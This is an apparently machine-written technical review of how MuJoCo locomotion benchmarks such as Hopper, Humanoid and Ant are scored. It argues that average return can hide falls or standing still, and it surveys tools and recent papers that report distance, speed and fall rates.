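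| Task | True | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 | 1.2% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
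| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Maze, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87.3% |
| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

Of the ten Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets tested, only the random HalfCheetah data qualified, and only narrowly. The other four tasks kept were the two mazes, a traffic simulation and a kitchen task. In the maze data, a ball travels to many different places, so the data doesn't reveal which destination earns the reward.

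With zero rewards, AWR weights all recorded actions equally, which makes it identical to behavioural cloning. With a positive constant, it gives more weight to actions from longer episodes, so it can learn from when the robots fell. The constant did better than zero on all five Hopper datasets and on three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where episode length carries no information. Each result used three seeds, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

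The Hopper rows have a more serious weakness. With the true reward, AWR reached only 572 on the expert data, which is less than a motionless Hopper earns, while ATAC and PSPI reached expert level on data of the same kind. AWR's low degradation on the expert data could therefore mean either that the task doesn't need a reward or that AWR learned badly with both the true reward and the trivial one. On the medium-replay Hopper data, AWR showed no degradation, but ATAC's score dropped from 101.5 to at most 77.2 with a wrong reward. Whether a dataset can test reward learning therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

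### Fixed-length versions of the robots

For agents that learn by trial and error, the direct remedy is to stop ending episodes early. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a suite of environments built for this purpose. The suite adapts common benchmarks, including the MuJoCo robots, by removing hints about the reward, such as episode boundaries or a score visible in the observation. The observation also includes everything needed to calculate the true reward, so an algorithm could in principle learn it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, has published trained policies for the seals versions of all six robots discussed here.

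The seals code includes two general tools for hiding the end of an episode. One puts the agent in an artificial absorbing state, where the environment ignores its actions and keeps returning the same observation and reward. The other resets the environment without signalling that the episode ended. With either tool, a constant learned reward gives every policy the same return, so the sign of the reward no longer matters.

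The imitation library goes further and by default blocks training with GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based method on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Users can override this, and the maintainers accept some reasons for doing so, but they still want researchers to disclose it. For instance, if the termination rule only detects falls and the robot has to solve a Rubik's cube, knowing that falls are bad reveals very little about how to do the task. That reason doesn't apply to Hopper, where avoiding falls is a large part of the task.

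Fixed-length episodes slow learning compared with episodes that can end early, as the maintainers acknowledge and Sun and colleagues showed in experiments with TD3. A poor score on a fixed-length Hopper may therefore reflect a bad learned reward or a harder exploration problem. Training a second agent on the true reward in the same environment would help distinguish these explanations.

Hiding the end of the episode also does not change how the score is calculated, so a Hopper that has learned only to balance can still earn the return for standing still.

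## Attempts to report locomotion separately from the reward

Suppose two Humanoids both score about 6,000 under the default reward. One shuffles forward at 0.8 metres per second until the time limit. The other runs at 5 metres per second and falls after 533 steps. Ignoring the control and contact costs, their returns are

shuffler: 1,000 × (5 + 1.25 × 0.8) = 6,000

runner: 533 × (5 + 1.25 × 5) = 5,996

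Each step lasts 0.015 seconds, or five simulator frames of 0.003 seconds. (The Farama Foundation's Humanoid page also gives the frame time as 0.001 seconds, but its own calculation uses 0.003.) The other figures follow from simple arithmetic:

| | Shuffler | Runner |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the survival bonus | 5,000 | 2,665 |
| Points from moving forward | 1,000 | 3,331 |
| Distance | 12 m | 40 m |
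| Mean speed while upright | 0.8 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps (15 s) | 533 steps (8 s) |
| Share of episodes that end in a fall | 0% | 100% |

The two robots differ in every row, although their returns are only 4 points apart. Effort would be worth reporting too, but it can't be determined from the example. Humanoid's control cost is at most 0.27 points per step, so even a very wasteful gait barely changes the return.

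The runner travels farther and faster, but the shuffler has longer episodes and falls less often, so which robot ranks higher depends on the measure. Averages can also mislead. A third Humanoid that ran at 5 metres per second for the whole episode 53% of the time and tripped on its first step the rest of the time would have about the same average return, distance and episode length as the runner, but it would fall in 47% of episodes instead of all of them.

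### What Gymnasium already returns

An experimenter can get all of these figures from Gymnasium without any extra simulation. In version 5, Humanoid's `info` record includes `reward_survive`, `reward_forward` and `reward_ctrl`, as well as the robot's position, even if the policy itself can't see the position. Resetting the environment now returns the starting position too. The calculations are short:

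- Distance is the last `x_position` minus the first.
- Mean speed is that distance divided by the number of steps times 0.015 seconds.
- The share of falls is the share of episodes that end with the termination signal and not the time-limit signal.
- Effort is the total of `reward_ctrl` divided by the control weight, with the sign reversed.

The record also has an entry called `distance_from_origin`, but it doesn't measure forward progress, because it also increases when a robot runs sideways. The termination signal is an imperfect count of falls too, because Ant's episodes also end if its torso rises above 1 metre, according to the Farama Foundation, so a big jump would count as a fall.

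Logs from before version 5 need more care because some of their entries were wrong. Researchers also have to save the data during evaluation, because readers can't recover the distances from a paper that publishes only a learning curve of returns.

### Reward vectors that still contain the bonus

MO-Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library for multi-objective reinforcement learning, provides environments with separate rewards for objectives such as speed and control cost. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a set of policies, each suited to a different preference between the objectives, as Felten, Alegre and colleagues explain in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Users who want a single reward again can apply a wrapper that returns a weighted sum of the separate rewards, as described in the Farama Foundation's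 *MO-Gymnasium is a standardized API and a suite of environments*.

Separate rewards work well for HalfCheetah, which has no survival bonus. They don't isolate movement for Ant, because the healthy reward and the contact cost are added to all objectives, according to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Ant* page. An Ant that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore scores nearly 1,000 each for forward and sideways speed. A forward score of 1,500 could come from an Ant that walked 25 metres in a full episode, or from one that ran 60 metres at 4 metres per second and fell after 300 steps.

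There may be a good reason to add the survival bonus to every objective. If the weights on the objectives sum to 1, the combined reward contains the bonus exactly once, whatever the user's preferences, so every policy has the same incentive to stay up. That is a reason to include the bonus in training, but including it makes the individual objectives worse measurements.

The Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* page lists two objectives, forward speed and control cost, and doesn't mention the survival bonus. It also gives 1.25 and 0.1 as the weights that recover the ordinary Humanoid reward. But a weighted sum of speed and control cost alone would omit the bonus of 5 points per step, so either the two entries already include the bonus or the formula is incomplete. The speed entry is therefore worth checking against `x_position` before using it as a speed.

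Published work has the same problem. *Momba* (2026), which tests larger networks for multi-objective learning, gives the formulas for its version of Ant:

forward objective = forward speed + C

sideways objective = sideways speed + C

C = 1 − 0.5 × (sum of squared actions)

*Momba* (2026) scores a set of policies by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area the set covers above a reference point, here zero on both. Episodes last up to 500 steps. If the returns are undiscounted, an Ant that never moves scores 500 on both objectives and has a hypervolume of 250,000, although neither objective is supposed to reward standing still.

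*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the survival bonus to 1 for both Walker2d and Humanoid, which is a fifth of the usual value for Humanoid. By contrast, *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* treats survival as a separate objective, so its speed entry contains only speed.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) ranks the objectives instead of weighting them, which avoids having to decide how many metres of forward movement a second of standing is worth. The Humanoid's objectives are, in order, to stay healthy, move forward and limit its control cost. A motionless Humanoid can therefore get a perfect score on the top-ranked objective, so readers would need to see all three scores to know whether it walked.

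### Eureka's separate fitness function

A more complete separation uses one function to train the robot and another to judge it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, needed this because they were comparing rewards with each other, and the return under either reward would have favoured the policy trained on it. Their system uses a language model, GPT-4, to write rewards as computer code:

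1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the environment's source code, with the existing reward removed.
2. It writes 16 candidate rewards, and PPO trains a policy on each.
3. A fixed fitness function, which GPT-4 can't change, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, together with a record of how each of its terms and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new candidates.

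The search runs for five rounds and starts afresh five times, so it can try 400 rewards for each task.

For Ant and Humanoid, the fitness function is the change in distance from one step to the next, which is effectively speed. The human-written rewards include much more. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) gives the code for the Humanoid reward in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel. This reward has terms for facing the target, staying upright and staying alive, and it penalises large actions, energy use and joints near their limits. A robot trained on one of GPT-4's rewards might therefore run faster than one trained on the human-written reward but score lower on that reward.

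GPT-4's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, most of which involved robot hands, and matched or beat them on all nine Isaac Gym tasks, including Ant and Humanoid. Ma and colleagues also tried MuJoCo's Humanoid, where the robot reached a speed of 7.68 with GPT-4's reward and 5.92 with the official one, possibly in metres per second.

This is a much clearer claim about movement than a difference in return, but it doesn't test the two rewards neutrally. The search picked GPT-4's reward because it did well on the same fitness function later used to evaluate it, and nobody ran a similar search over variations of the official reward. On the other hand, researchers had tuned PPO's settings for the human-written rewards in Isaac Gym, which would have given those rewards an advantage.

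Speed also has the opposite weakness to return, because it doesn't account for falls. The runner in the opening example always falls, yet its mean speed is six times the shuffler's. The MuJoCo comparison gives only the two speeds, so it doesn't show how long either robot stayed up.

In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person watched the Humanoid and described in plain words how its running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty students then watched videos of this robot and the one from the automatic search, in random order. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, which ran slightly slower but had a steadier, safer-looking gait.

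Eureka also shows that breaking the reward down into its terms is useful during development. When Ma and colleagues removed the record of individual terms and gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. They instruct GPT-4 to rescale any term much larger than the others, and Humanoid's survival bonus would be an obvious candidate.

### What sixteen recent papers report

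Sixteen preprints from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of current practice. They are the distinct results of two searches for reinforcement learning on Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots, one for papers from January 2025 onwards and the other for papers from January 2026 onwards. The search terms included "average return", which favours papers that report it, so the counts below can't be generalised to the field.

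Thirteen of the sixteen papers present their results as return, or as a score that appears to come from it. They don't give distance, speed or rate of falls alongside those results, though some may report such figures elsewhere. *Application of linear regression and quasi-Newton methods to the deep reinforcement learning* (2025) and *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) are typical and give one averaged score per robot. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) also relies on average return when it says that some rival algorithms don't solve Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid "in a meaningful way".

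Of the other three, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows its results on video because it trained robots to perform movements that had no existing reward, such as a double backflip by Hopper. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Hopper's goal as hopping as far as possible while keeping its balance, but its task descriptions include no measure of distance or balance.

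Only *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) clearly evaluates its robots by something other than the training reward. It trains Hopper and Walker2d on a reward that combines survival, speed and effort, in episodes of up to 250 steps. It then calculates a success score from the distance travelled and the average squared action over 50 evaluation episodes. It averages effort over the episode because every trained policy hit the motor limit at some point, so a limit on the largest action would have failed all of them.

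Some of the return-only results are hard to interpret. On Humanoid-v5, *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) reports 4,988 for ordinary SAC and 5,228 for its own energy-saving method. Both are close to the standing-still return of 5,000, but they could also come from robots that ran and fell. If both scores use the default reward, the gain of 240 points could come from 3 metres of extra travel, 48 more steps upright or, in principle, lower effort alone. The standard deviations are about 500, so there may be no real gain.

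Some comparisons are still useful despite the ambiguity. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), the new algorithm scores 5,180 on Humanoid after 3 million training steps and PPO scores 942. PPO's score corresponds to at most 188 steps per episode, and a robot would have to move at about 18 metres per second to earn 5,180 points in that time. The new algorithm's robot therefore almost certainly stayed up longer than PPO's. The score doesn't show whether it walked any real distance, since 5,180 points guarantee only about 2 metres.

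A motionless HalfCheetah scores 0, so a negative return is worse than doing nothing. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports returns of −151 for PPO, −137 for GRPO and −111 for its own variant, CMAPPO, and says that CMAPPO wins. The control cost of random actions is about 200 points per episode, so CMAPPO may have scored highest simply because it used less torque than the others.

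Normalised scores make the return from standing still even harder to see. *Vintix II* (2026) lists a random score of 118 and an expert score of 7,522 for Humanoid. If the scale runs linearly from 0 for random to 1 for expert, a Humanoid that stands still scores 0.66 and a Hopper that stands still scores 0.29.

*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) plots the distribution of returns over 250 episodes per seed, rather than reporting only an average. This plot would identify the third Humanoid in the opening example, whose returns are either near 11,250 or near zero, but wouldn't distinguish the shuffler from the runner, because both get about 6,000 in every episode.

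### Arguments for keeping a single score

The practical argument for reporting return is that it lets researchers reuse each other's results. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) list identical mean returns for three rival algorithms on all five robots, which suggests that they used the same runs. Repeating those runs would have taken a lot of computation. A paper that reported distance instead would have no earlier figures to compare with.

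That is a good reason to keep reporting return, but not a reason to leave out distance. Researchers who share their logs could share the positions too. The first researchers to report distance would still have to rerun the older algorithms or leave those entries blank, so they would do most of the extra work.

It is reasonable to compare optimisers by return. An algorithm that earns 5,000 points by making a robot stand still has optimised the reward it was given, and it seems wrong to mark it down for not walking. But a claim about better locomotion still needs a measure of movement, because return and distance can rank algorithms differently, as they did in Pagliuca and colleagues' experiments.

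The objection also assumes that the composite reward is the agreed objective, which competitors have an interest in questioning. In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, a GitHub user reported that an agent in a simulated walking competition had earned 47 points with a single long footstep and lost only about 10 to the penalties for effort and for missing the target speed. The user concluded that an agent could collect almost all of the available reward without leaving its starting position. Contest organisers can fix the formula before the next round, but a benchmark with ten years of published scores is much harder to change.

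Researchers may also pick whichever metric makes their algorithm look best, and a longer table of results gives them more to choose from. Suppose two algorithms are equally good and a paper tests five independent metrics at the usual 5% level. The chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With five metrics on each of five robots, it is 72%. Real metrics are correlated, so the true figures would be lower.

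The remedy is to choose the metrics before running the experiment and report all of them. Even with a single score, researchers still have to decide how to summarise it. *CARE-VI* (2026) averages the last ten evaluations of each run, the policy-dual-averaging paper averages the last five, and *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses the area under the whole learning curve. An algorithm that learns fast and then stalls would do better on area under the curve than on an average of the last evaluations.

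Every task metric can also be gamed. A robot can gain distance by diving at the end of an episode, save effort by lying down, and avoid falls by never taking a step. No single metric would be a safe replacement for return, particularly if researchers selected policies on it, as Eureka does with speed. Reporting several metrics together makes gaming easier to spot, because a motionless robot has no falls but covers no distance, while a robot that dives gains distance but falls in every episode.

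Researchers who work with physical robots already report several measures of locomotion. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking controllers for three humanoids, including two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. They measured how accurately the robots followed speed commands, how quickly they responded, how well they withstood disturbances, how closely they matched recorded human movement, and whether simulated results held up on the hardware. They also compared the gait on one Atlas with that of the manufacturer's own controller, which plans footsteps and isn't trained by reinforcement learning. That controller has no training return, so they had to compare how the robot walked.
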